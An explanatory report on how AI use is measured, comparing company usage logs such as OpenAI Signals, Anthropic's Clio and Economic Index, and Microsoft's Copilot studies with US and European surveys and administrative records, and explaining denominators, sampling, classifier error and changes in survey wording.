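# Measuring real-world AI use: company usage data compared with surveys and public records

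## What is there to measure, and who holds the records?

Measuring AI use means finding out how many people and firms use artificial intelligence, how much, for what purposes, and with what results. Governments want these figures for decisions about jobs, schools, crime and safety. Some figures come from companies that sell AI, such as OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes its rival Claude. Others come from statistical agencies, central banks and universities, which survey people and firms or use existing government records. The two sets of figures can differ so much that it is hard to tell they describe the same technology.

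About 18 percent of US firms used AI in December 2025, according to a Census Bureau survey of businesses. In November, about 41 percent of US workers reported using generative AI (which produces text, images or sound on request) for their jobs. Both figures appear in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025).

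All of these can be correct. The first two divide different counts by different totals, and the third is a count that isn't divided by a total.

The share of firms that use AI can be much lower than the share of workers whose employers use it. About 95 percent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but those firms employ only about 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers, and Allen found that the largest firms are also the most likely to use AI. Suppose an economy had ten firms, nine with 5 workers each and one with 155, and only the largest used AI. Then 10 percent of firms would use AI, but 77.5 percent of workers would have an employer that does. If 80 people at the large firm used it themselves, 40 percent of workers would be users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports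 that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Different denominators don't explain the whole gap. 41% of workers use AI, but only 32% work at firms that reported using it. Either some people use AI at firms whose respondent answered "no" or "do not know", or the two surveys differ in whom they reach and what they count as use.

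Unlike the two US percentages, the 800 million figure covers the whole world and every purpose. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which drew on OpenAI's internal data, found that about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025 and that more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work. OpenAI's total includes a student in Jakarta who asks ChatGPT for a recipe, though neither US percentage does. It leaves out an accountant in Ohio who uses only Microsoft's Copilot and is included in the 41 percent.

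### Five quantities and their denominators

"AI use" covers at least five quantities that a government might want, and each needs its own fraction.

Adoption is whether a person or firm uses AI at all in a stated period. The numerator is the number of users, and the denominator is everyone who could have been one: all adults, all workers or all firms. The period matters a lot. In the survey behind the 41 percent figure, about 35 percent of workers had used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it every day. A company's own records supply only the numerator, so converting 700 million weekly users into a tenth of the world's adults requires a population figure from another source.

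Intensity is the amount of AI use per user, measured in messages, hours or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (Orland, 2025) reported that ChatGPT handled over 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. With roughly 700 million weekly users, that is between three and four messages per user per day. This average hides wide variation, since a programmer who works with a chatbot all afternoon and someone who tries it once that week both count as one weekly user.

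For the mix of tasks, each share is the number of messages or conversations of one kind divided by the total. These shares are easy to misread when the total is growing, because one kind of use can grow while its share falls. Non-work messages rose from about 53 percent of ChatGPT use in June 2024 to about 72 percent a year later, so the share of work messages fell by about 19 points. But Orland also reports that total daily messages grew from about 451 million to 2.6 billion over the same year, which means that work messages more than tripled, from roughly 210 million a day to roughly 720 million.

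Misuse is harder to measure because there are several reasonable fractions, each measuring something different. Two are harmful conversations per million conversations and accounts with at least one harmful conversation per million accounts. A third, which the police would probably prefer, is the share of all frauds in which the fraudster used AI. A company can attempt the first two, but it can't compute the third from its own records because it doesn't know how many frauds there were. Even the numerator requires a judgement about intent. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, describes a user who asks for an email requesting an unpaid payment. The user may be running a phishing scam or may just be embarrassed about asking an acquaintance for money, and the text of the chat can be identical in both cases.

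Harm is the injury, loss or unfairness that follows from use. The numerator is the number of people harmed because of AI, and the denominator is the number of people whom that use could have affected. Many of these people, such as scam targets or job applicants whose CVs a model rejected, may never have used a chatbot. It is difficult to establish that AI caused a harm, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Parents and teachers expected ChatGPT to bring a surge of cheating, Nicholas notes, but early research found that high-school students were cheating no more than before. A count of essays written with ChatGPT would not have shown this, since some of those students would presumably have cheated by other means.

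It can be impossible to judge a policy without data on how people use AI. In 2024 researchers found that leading chatbots gave wrong information about US elections, such as incorrect polling places, and Google soon afterwards stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions. Nicholas points out that without knowing how many people had used Gemini for election information, and how they had used it, nobody could tell whether the block mostly prevented false answers or useful ones.

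### Three families of source

Telemetry is the set of records that a provider's systems make automatically when someone uses its product: conversation logs, and counts of users, messages and tokens. No single company holds all of it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) traces who holds which records along the supply chain. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the application, so it sees everything that happens there. The language-learning app Duolingo Max runs on an OpenAI model. Duolingo receives the users' data, and the model's host processes it too, often under a promise of confidentiality. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine, in which case no company has a record of its use. Companies publish only part of the telemetry they hold. OpenAI's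 regularly updated public dataset covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, but only from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, which individuals generally manage for themselves, so it leaves out organizations such as a bank that buys ChatGPT for its whole staff.

Surveys can measure adoption rates because they include people and firms that do not use AI. They give less detail about how people use it, since a respondent can say that she used AI for work last week but could hardly list her forty requests.

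Administrative data are records kept to run a programme or enforce a law, such as payroll, tax, layoff-notice, health and crime records. They are closest to the outcomes that governments care about, and they cover people who don't appear in any chatbot company's data. However, they seldom include information about AI. A payroll file can show that a translator lost her job in March, but not whether a language model contributed.

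| | Telemetry | Surveys | Administrative data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | AI developers, model hosts, app makers, some employers | Statistical agencies, central banks, universities, pollsters | Tax, labour, health and police authorities; payroll firms |
| Whom it covers | Users of one product, often only some account types | A sample of people or firms, users and non-users alike | Everyone within reach of the programme or law |
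| How fast it arrives | At once for the company; for others, when the company publishes | Weeks to months | Weeks for some layoff notices; often a year or more for tax files |
| How detailed it is | Very, on what users typed; thin on who they are and what happened next | Good on job, age and employer; rough on use | Good on wages, jobs, diagnoses or offences; usually silent on AI |
| Who can check it | The company and any outsiders it admits | Anyone, where the producer releases its questions and data | Agency staff and approved researchers |

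The speeds vary within each column. The U.S. Census Bureau's business survey comes out every two weeks, but the answers to its more detailed AI questions, which ran from November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026, didn't appear until May 7, according to *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

### Samples, coverage and weights

Four ideas from statistics come up whenever these sources disagree. The first is coverage, the part of the population, or of all AI use, that a source can capture. ChatGPT's logs don't cover the use of Claude, for example, and a survey of firms doesn't cover teenagers at home.

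In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being chosen. Statisticians can use these chances to calculate how much error random selection is likely to cause. But some of those chosen may not answer. The Census Bureau contacts firms in groups of 200,000, and in late 2025 it received about 20,000 responses per survey on average. If the firms that answer differ in their AI use from those that don't, the result will be biased.

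Selection bias is error that arises because the people observed differ from those not observed in the thing being measured. It is a much larger problem for telemetry than for surveys, because users select themselves instead of being sampled. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) compared conversations on the consumer version of Claude with US employment. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 32 percent of the conversations and 3.4 percent of jobs, while food preparation accounted for 0.7 percent of the conversations and 8.8 percent of jobs. Collecting more conversations would give a more precise picture of Claude's users but would not make them representative of the workforce.

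The usual remedy is weighting, which counts some observations more than others so that the sample's make-up matches the population's. Using the figures above, a statistician would count each computing conversation as about a tenth of a conversation and each food-preparation conversation as twelve or thirteen. This corrects the mix of occupations, but it assumes that the few kitchen workers who talk to Claude resemble the many who don't. That seems doubtful, since the ones who do may well be the ones who write menus and order stock. Yin and Ogut note that no existing source links a representative group of workers to the time they spend on each task, so researchers can't currently observe this second kind of selection.

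### Why chats leave so little behind

Much of what people post on social media is public, so outside researchers have for years been able to count posts and follow a rumour without the company's help. But people mostly use chatbots in private, one-to-one exchanges, as Nicholas observes, and only the user and the provider see them. The public sees only what somebody chooses to share, such as a screenshot, a news report, or a finished text that usually carries no sign that it came from a chatbot. Civil-society groups' databases of AI incidents draw on such public sources, so they contain only the cases that somebody noticed and made public.

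Outsiders can probe a chatbot with hostile requests, a practice called red-teaming. This can show that a model will, for example, explain how to forge a document, but not how many people ask it to. When Nicholas wrote in August 2024, AI companies gave outsiders no information about how people used their products. Several now publish regular summaries, which is an improvement, but the companies still decide what goes into them.

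### Accuracy and independence

Arguments about company data tend to treat two questions as one: whether a figure is accurate and whether its producer is independent. A figure is accurate if it is close to the true value of what it is meant to measure. A producer is independent if it is free to choose what to count and when to publish, and doesn't gain or lose by the answer. A figure can meet either standard without meeting the other. Official statistics, which government or international bodies produce under published rules on method and release, are meant to meet both.

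The Census Bureau has no stake in how many factories use AI, but its figures depend on how it words the question. Until November 2025 it asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and then it widened the question to any business function. Allen records that measured adoption in manufacturing jumped by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 percent. Factories surely did not take up AI at that rate in a few weeks, so the earlier figure was much too low as an estimate of the share of manufacturers using AI at all.

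OpenAI's servers record every message, which no survey respondent could do from memory. But OpenAI also profits from a large user count, and it cited "more than 1 billion weekly active users" in *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, an announcement about its advertising business. By September 2026 its figure was 1.2 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that, by the method in OpenAI's 2025 study, the count adds up log-ins and, for visitors without an account, browser cookies, so one person with two accounts or two devices can appear twice. OpenAI's researchers had acknowledged this in a footnote, and there is no evidence of deliberate manipulation. The total may be an accurate count of log-ins and cookies, but nobody outside the company can work out how many people it represents.

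Complete records can also mislead when the people in them have something to gain. *When Less Is More* (2026) examined a firm that set its employees a monthly target for AI queries and logged the text and time of every query. Repeated queries clustered just before the deadline and became rarer when the firm lowered the target, although the tool had not changed. The log therefore included queries that employees made to meet the target.

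Independence matters most in choosing what to release. A company could publish only true figures and still mislead by leaving out the awkward ones, and Nicholas warns that firms can bend transparency reports to their own interests. OpenAI describes its published usage data as a contribution to "public infrastructure". That may be sincere, but public infrastructure is usually judged by whether its owner can close it, and the researchers' credentials do not change OpenAI's control over its logs. David Deming, a Harvard economist, co-wrote the study of those logs and also worked on the survey behind the 41 percent figure. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) released a public tracker for that survey in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. OpenAI cannot withhold the survey's data, but it could decline to open its logs for a second study.

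Changing who produces a flawed count would not fix it either. Stein and colleagues point out that Britain's Office for National Statistics can legally require businesses to hand over specified data. If it obtained ChatGPT's weekly totals this way and published them, the figure would have an independent producer but would still include the duplicate cookies.

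## How do AI companies turn private conversations into statistics?

A company can count messages without reading them, but to learn what share concern work, cooking or fraud, it needs to know what they say. No human staff could read 2.6 billion messages a day, and human readers would also see strangers' medical worries and business plans. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft therefore have language models read and label a sample, and they publish only totals. They differ in which conversations they sample, how they choose categories and how they hide small groups.

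### Clio: categories from the bottom up

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to turn private conversations into statistics, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. The paper's main analysis began with a random sample of one million conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude. The system records several attributes of each conversation. Ordinary software counts the turns, while a model identifies the language and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out private details.

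Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm sorts these embeddings into groups, sometimes thousands of them. It places a chosen number of centre points among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A model writes a title and description for each group from a sample of its summaries, and Clio gathers the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

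Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then reads the descriptions of the remaining groups and removes any that contain private information, which Anthropic defines broadly enough to protect a village of 100 people or a business of 15. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final groups.

This protection excludes anything that only a handful of people use Claude for, however important it is. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Anthropic can see more than it publishes, because when it looks for abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and lets a few authorized employees trace results to accounts.

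To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, since a user may ask for a cover letter and then a recipe. The categories can also be too vague to be useful. In a demonstration on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share, a question about metaphysics and one about reducing a graphics chip's workload both fell under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

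Building categories from the data lets analysts find uses they didn't think to look for. But two runs may produce different categories, and several categories in a single run may describe the same behaviour, so they are a poor basis for tracking change over time.

### From conversations to occupations

For the Anthropic Economic Index, its regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic uses a model to assign conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. O*NET lists about 20,000 tasks across more than 900 occupations, and labour economists already use its categories, so Anthropic can compare AI use with employment data. For each task, researchers look up the occupation that typically performs it and what that occupation pays. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that conversations matched to marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as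 those matched to editors' tasks.

The match describes the task rather than the user, so if a café owner asks Claude to plan an advertising campaign, the conversation may count towards marketing managers. Anthropic says it can't conclusively identify the jobs of the people making requests.

Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where can AI be used?* that O*NET's tasks also often combine several activities. One task is "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs". A user who asked only which method to choose could be counted under the whole task, even though she would still have to do the laboratory work herself. Cai and colleagues split the database into 15,989 simpler activities, such as "select method", partly to avoid this problem.

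### *How People Use ChatGPT*: categories chosen in advance

OpenAI's researchers, Chatterji and colleagues, chose their categories before looking at the data. According to Harvard's summary, they used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. These came from the Free, Plus and Pro plans, so the sample contained no business accounts. Software removed identifying details, and then models labelled each sampled message by whether it was for paid work, by topic, by O*NET activity, and by whether the user was asking for information, requesting a piece of work or just expressing something. The researchers saw the labels but not the messages.

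OpenAI's topic classifier has 24 categories and is a modified version of one that its internal teams already used, according to the newsletter forklightning. OpenAI combines these categories into broader groups, and some of the boundaries are fairly arbitrary. For example, recipes count as "seeking information", while fitness advice counts as "practical guidance". The work classifier has only two labels, work and non-work, so homework presumably counts as non-work. Anthropic has a separate category for coursework, so the two companies' shares of personal use aren't directly comparable.

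Chatterji and colleagues published most of their instructions to the models, so outsiders can test them. The blog *Thoughtful Technologist* gave the work classifier an invented work conversation that ended with a casual remark, and the classifier labelled it as non-work. The blog suggests that errors like this might explain why non-work use appeared to grow so fast, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason. The study chose a random message from each conversation, so a closing "thanks" would matter only if it was the message chosen. Such errors would also produce a trend only if people had started making many more casual remarks in their work conversations.

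The blog's criticism of the validation is stronger. The researchers compared the classifiers' labels with human judgements on only 149 WildChat conversations, and the humans often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.46 on topic and 0.13 on the quality of the interaction, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't agree on whether a message is "practical guidance" or "seeking information", it may have no correct label.

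OpenAI also studied how use varied by occupation and education, using a data clean room, which lets researchers analyse combined data without seeing individual records. An outside vendor held the data, and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries. The clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A researcher could learn what share of managers' messages concerned work, for example, but would get no result for an occupation with 60 users in the sample.

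### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI (2026) launched Signals in February to turn this one-off study into a series updated quarterly. OpenAI's data dictionary for the first release describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month from consumer accounts. Small weights correct for days when the company's systems logged too many or too few messages.

Signals and the 2025 study sample differently, so their figures don't form a single series. The study drew conversations at random and then took one message from each, whereas Signals draws directly from all messages. Suppose there are two conversations, one with 19 messages about programming and one with a single question about dinner. The study's method would give programming an expected share of 50 percent, and the Signals method would give it 95 percent. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* says this change makes some reported shares differ.

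According to the same document, the first release excluded people who declared an age under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages, and users whose accounts OpenAI had deactivated or banned. It also excluded deleted conversations. Signals is a poor guide to misuse because excluding banned accounts removes many of the users OpenAI has caught. It is less clear how OpenAI treated people who gave no age. The methodology page says the sample excluded users who reported being under 18, while the dictionary says the messages came from accounts with a declared age of at least 18.

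OpenAI also adds random noise to its counts, a technique known as differential privacy. The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon, which OpenAI set at 2. Adding or removing one message can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a very small allowance for failure. The methodology page describes this as protection for individuals and even small groups, but the dictionary's guarantee covers only a single message, so someone with many messages in the sample has weaker protection. Few people will have more than one, because the sample of 100,000 messages a month is less than one in every 700,000 that users send.

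The amount of noise depends on how much one message could affect the published tables. A message can appear in at most 21 of them and count for at most 1.5 in each, so OpenAI calculates its maximum combined effect as √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87. For a month with 78 billion messages, the dictionary's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 20 messages per count. OpenAI adds less than that because sampling already provides some privacy. Noise of 20 messages would hardly change a count of 50,000, but it could change a count of 100 by a fifth. The series for small US states are therefore much less reliable than the global ones.

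In August, OpenAI added figures for individual countries to the dataset, which it announced in *From asking to doing* (2026). By October, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had released the third version, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The individual series also leaves out Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the series probably underrepresents both technical and business use.

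Some of what OpenAI publishes under the Signals name uses data other than the monthly sample. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up. It used 0.1 percent of the accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026, and left out anyone who sent no messages in the 28 days after creating an account, so the result describes people who started using ChatGPT rather than everyone who signed up.

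### Microsoft's Copilot studies

Microsoft researchers used similar methods in *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) to classify 200,000 conversations that US users had with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, in the first nine months of 2024. They matched each conversation to O*NET activities twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the chatbot did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user is operating office equipment but the chatbot is teaching. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common. If such a conversation gets only one label, the choice of label affects whether AI seems to be doing people's jobs or helping with them.

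Microsoft's *Copilot Usage Report 2025* covered far more conversations, 37.5 million between January and September 2025, but excluded business and education accounts. Neither study covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version employers buy for their staff.

| Source | What it samples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clio, in Tamkin and colleagues | Conversations on Claude's Free and Pro plans | Business plans, software that calls Claude directly, and groups below the minimum size |
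| Economic Index, June 2026, by Anthropic | Chat, agent sessions and software that connects directly to Anthropic | Software that reaches Claude through another company's cloud service |
| *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues | Messages on the Free, Plus and Pro plans | Business accounts, and job groups of fewer than 100 users |
| Signals, by OpenAI | Messages on individual plans | Business accounts, Codex, declared minors, training opt-outs, deleted chats and banned accounts |
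| Microsoft's two studies | Conversations with the consumer version of Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot |

These exclusions determine which users are missing from the logs. The classifiers can also be wrong about the users who remain.

### How classifier errors distort a share

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a classifier that looks for one kind of conversation. Sensitivity is the share of the conversations of that kind that it finds. Specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves out. Together they determine the share that the company will report:

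apparent share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Suppose 0.1 percent of conversations involve some rare use, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. In a million conversations there are 1,000 real cases, and the classifier finds 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,000, or 999 conversations. In total it flags 1,899 conversations, more than half of them wrongly, so the apparent share is about 0.19 percent, nearly twice the true figure.

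The same classifier would understate a common use. If the true share were 30 percent, it would report about 27 percent, because the cases it missed would far outnumber the false alarms. With these error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true share of about 1 percent, so the classifier overstates rarer uses and understates more common ones.

Errors also make trends look smaller than they are. If the rare use doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of conversations, the reported share would rise from 0.19 to 0.28 percent, an increase of less than 50 percent.

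Analysts can reverse the formula to estimate the true share, but only if they know the error rates precisely. If the specificity were 99.8 percent and the analyst believed it was 99.9, the corrected estimate for the rare use would be 0.21 percent, still about double the true share. A validation set of 149 conversations is too small to provide that precision. Even if a classifier made no false alarms on 149 conversations of other kinds, analysts could be 95 percent confident only that its false-alarm rate was below about 2 percent. At a rate of 2 percent, a use that never occurred would appear to make up 2 percent of conversations. A small validation set matters much less for the finding that over 70 percent of ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work, since an error of a few points wouldn't change the conclusion.

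Error rates can also differ between kinds of conversation. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with ratings from another model and found that the classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful and often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation. If people in one country used Claude mostly for translation, the measured share of explicit material could be lower there even if the true share was the same as elsewhere.

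### When the method changes

Earlier editions of the Economic Index each used a sample from a single week. In June 2026 Anthropic switched to sampling some conversations every day, which lets it track use by the hour. It also added a classifier that identifies what each conversation produces, such as a document or an explanation. It combined data from chat and Cowork, an agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and reported some results separately for Claude Code, its programming agent.

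Daily sampling is better than sampling a single week, because one week may not be typical. In mid-April, for example, Americans have to file their tax returns, and on April 14 tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Someone who compared a week in November with a week in April might wrongly conclude that people had started relying on Claude for tax advice. But switching to daily sampling also makes it harder to compare the new figures with earlier ones.

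The number of weekend days in a sample can also affect the results. Personal use accounts for about 35 percent of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. If every day had the same number of conversations, personal use would make up about 38.7 percent of conversations in a 30-day month with eight weekend days and about 39.7 percent in one with ten. A one-week sample avoids this problem because it always includes two weekend days.

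Adding agents is a bigger change because it alters what counts as a conversation. When people use chat or Cowork to write a blog post, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. The two count equally if a company counts conversations, but the chat counts 13 times as much if it counts messages, as OpenAI does. A move from chatbots to agents could therefore make writing seem to decline in message counts even if people were producing more of it.

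A change in the mix of products can also shift the statistics. Suppose that 40 percent of chats are personal but only 10 percent of agent sessions are. If agent sessions went from none of the sample to a quarter of it, the personal share would fall from 40 to 32.5 percent, even if nobody changed how they used either product. Readers can avoid this problem by comparing each product with itself over time, but that is difficult with the June edition's main results, which combine chat and Cowork.

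The Census Bureau caused the same kind of break when it reworded its question about AI. Statisticians can run the old and new methods side by side for a while to measure how much of the jump comes from the change in method. An AI company could do this fairly easily by applying both methods to the same month's conversations.

### The case for company logs

Despite these problems, logs have advantages over surveys because they record what people did at the time, while surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Anthropic can see that requests for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m. and that tax questions drop sharply the day after the US filing deadline. The tax pattern is also a useful check on the data, because the deadline is public and unrelated to Claude.

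Logs are also far more detailed than surveys. Clio found groups of people asking Claude to run Dungeons & Dragons games and to model traffic flow, uses that a government questionnaire is unlikely to list. The June edition distinguishes more than 30 kinds of output and estimates how much users left to Claude's judgement in each conversation. Surveys can still add information that logs lack, such as what users expect to happen to their jobs, and Anthropic has begun linking the two.

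Large samples are most useful for studying uncommon uses. In a sample of a million conversations, a use that makes up 0.5 percent appears 5,000 times. If a survey of 20,000 firms found that 18 percent used AI, and 0.5 percent of those used it for a particular purpose, only 18 firms would report it. Large samples are also cheap to analyse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

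Logs are most reliable for comparisons within one product over a short period, when the sampling method and the classifier stay the same. For example, recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. The classifier surely mislabels some conversations, but if its error rates are the same all day, false positives could not have created the evening peak and instead make it look smaller than it is.

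## Why do surveys of AI use give such different answers?

Company logs can't show how many people don't use AI, so estimates of how widely it is used usually come from surveys, but their results vary. Allen compared three US surveys from the last two months of 2025, and their headline figures for AI use at work were 18, 41 and 78 percent.

The lowest figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau sends to firms. The middle one comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which economists question workers. The highest is the share of workers whose firms use AI, and it comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives. Different denominators explain part of the spread, but a lot of it remains after adjusting for them.

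### Whom the surveys ask, and about what

The BTOS sample has about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, and the Census Bureau contacts each panel once every 12 weeks for a year. The survey covers nonfarm businesses with employees, according to a poster accompanying *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, so it leaves out a freelance illustrator who works alone. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results from the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 25.0 percent at the end of October 2026.

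The Real-Time Population Survey covers adults aged 18 to 64 and asks only about generative AI. In May 2026, 45.2 percent of employed respondents used it for their jobs (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Workers spent 6.3 percent of all working hours using it, or about 14 percent of a user's working time if users work the same hours as everyone else.

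Gallup, a polling company, surveys more than 20,000 US employees each quarter. It counts employees as AI users if they use AI at work at least a few times a year (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). By the second quarter of 2026, the share who met that definition had reached 52 percent (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*).

Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey agree best when they ask workers about daily use. Gallup found that 10 percent of employees used AI daily in August 2025 and 13 percent in February 2026, while the Real-Time Population Survey found 12 percent in November 2025. "Daily" leaves little room for interpretation, whereas someone who tried a chatbot once in March has to decide whether that counts as using AI at work. Allen also cites a survey in which 33 percent used generative AI daily, but that was a share of the people who used it for work. The equivalent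 figure in the Real-Time Population Survey is about 29 percent.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. The questionnaire lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and a firm counts as an AI user if it uses any of them for any business purpose, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees.

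| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | One respondent for each US firm | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% of firms, October 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | 45.2% of workers, May 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees | AI in their role at least a few times a year | 52% of employees, second quarter of 2026 |
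| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives of US firms | AI use by the firm | 78%, weighted by employment, November 2025 |
| Eurostat's enterprise survey | European firms with at least ten employees | Any of eight AI technologies, for any purpose | About 20% of EU firms, 2025 |

### How the Census Bureau's wording changed the result

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes at first, and about 10 percent did by late 2025. On November 17, 2025, the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions" and kept the rest of the question, and the measured rate rose to 17 percent.

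Some of this rise may have been real, because that autumn's government shutdown left a gap between the old and new series. But under the old wording the rate had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in a year, so most of the jump must have come from the new question. TechInformed reported that the Bureau considered the change large enough to start a new time series.

The old wording was narrow because the U.S. Census Bureau wanted to count AI that firms used to make what they sell and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, as it explains in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. But this excluded much of what firms do with AI. When the Bureau asked about individual functions in a supplement to the survey between November 2025 and February 2026, 52 percent of AI-using firms used it in sales and marketing, while production was among the least common functions. A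 furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered "no" in October and "yes" in December.

The differences between industries fit this explanation. Measured adoption rose by 47 percent in professional services, compared with 159 percent in manufacturing. Law firms and consultancies sell advice and documents, so when they use AI to write, they are often producing the service itself, which the old question already covered.

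The break also made it harder to check an apparent decline. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling among firms with at least 250 employees. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Under the old question, the rate for these firms fell from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent in August. Under the new one, it rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. The later rise makes a lasting decline unlikely, but the old series ended too soon to show whether the dip was real.

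The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order, described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence". The survey now asks whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The Bureau also replaced the examples with others, such as coding and price-setting, so any effect of the name would be hard to separate from the effect of the examples.

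The new wording doesn't seem to have changed the share of firms answering "yes" very much. Because each panel answers every 12 weeks, the fairest test is to compare a panel's answers with its previous ones. In Kent Applied's table, the rates for the first two panels to see the new wording rose 2.4 and 2.6 points from 12 weeks earlier. The rates for the two panels before them, which saw the old wording both times, rose 3.1 and 2.1 points.

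More firms may be unsure how to answer, though. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share choosing "do not know" has reached 13.9 percent, up from 10 or 11 percent in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

### Why the new question didn't reach 34 percent

Before the Census Bureau first reworded its question about AI use, economists had puzzled over why 35 to 40 percent of US workers used AI when only 5 to 7 percent of firms did. In an analysis for the St. Louis Fed, Bick, Blandin, Deming and two colleagues used European data to estimate how much AI use the question was missing.

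Eurostat's survey records whether a firm uses AI and for what purposes. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21 percent use it in production, compared with 35 percent in marketing and sales and 31 percent in organizing business processes. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was on average five times the share using it in production, and countries that were high on one measure tended to be high on the other.

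In early 2025, about 7 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in producing goods or services. If production use and total use were related as they are in Europe, about 34 percent of US firms would have been using AI for some purpose. By October, 10 percent reported using it in production, which implied total use of 45.4 percent, but 17 percent reported using AI in response to the new question.

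So the wording explains much less of the gap than the European data suggested. The economists tried removing firms with fewer than ten employees from the US figures, since Eurostat leaves them out and the Census Bureau includes them, but this made little difference. They think the form of the question matters more. Eurostat names eight technologies, while the Bureau asked one general question with a few examples. A shop owner whose accounting software reads invoices automatically may not think of it as AI until she sees image recognition on a list. They point out that the Bureau finds higher rates of use in its own supplements, which cover more technologies or functions.

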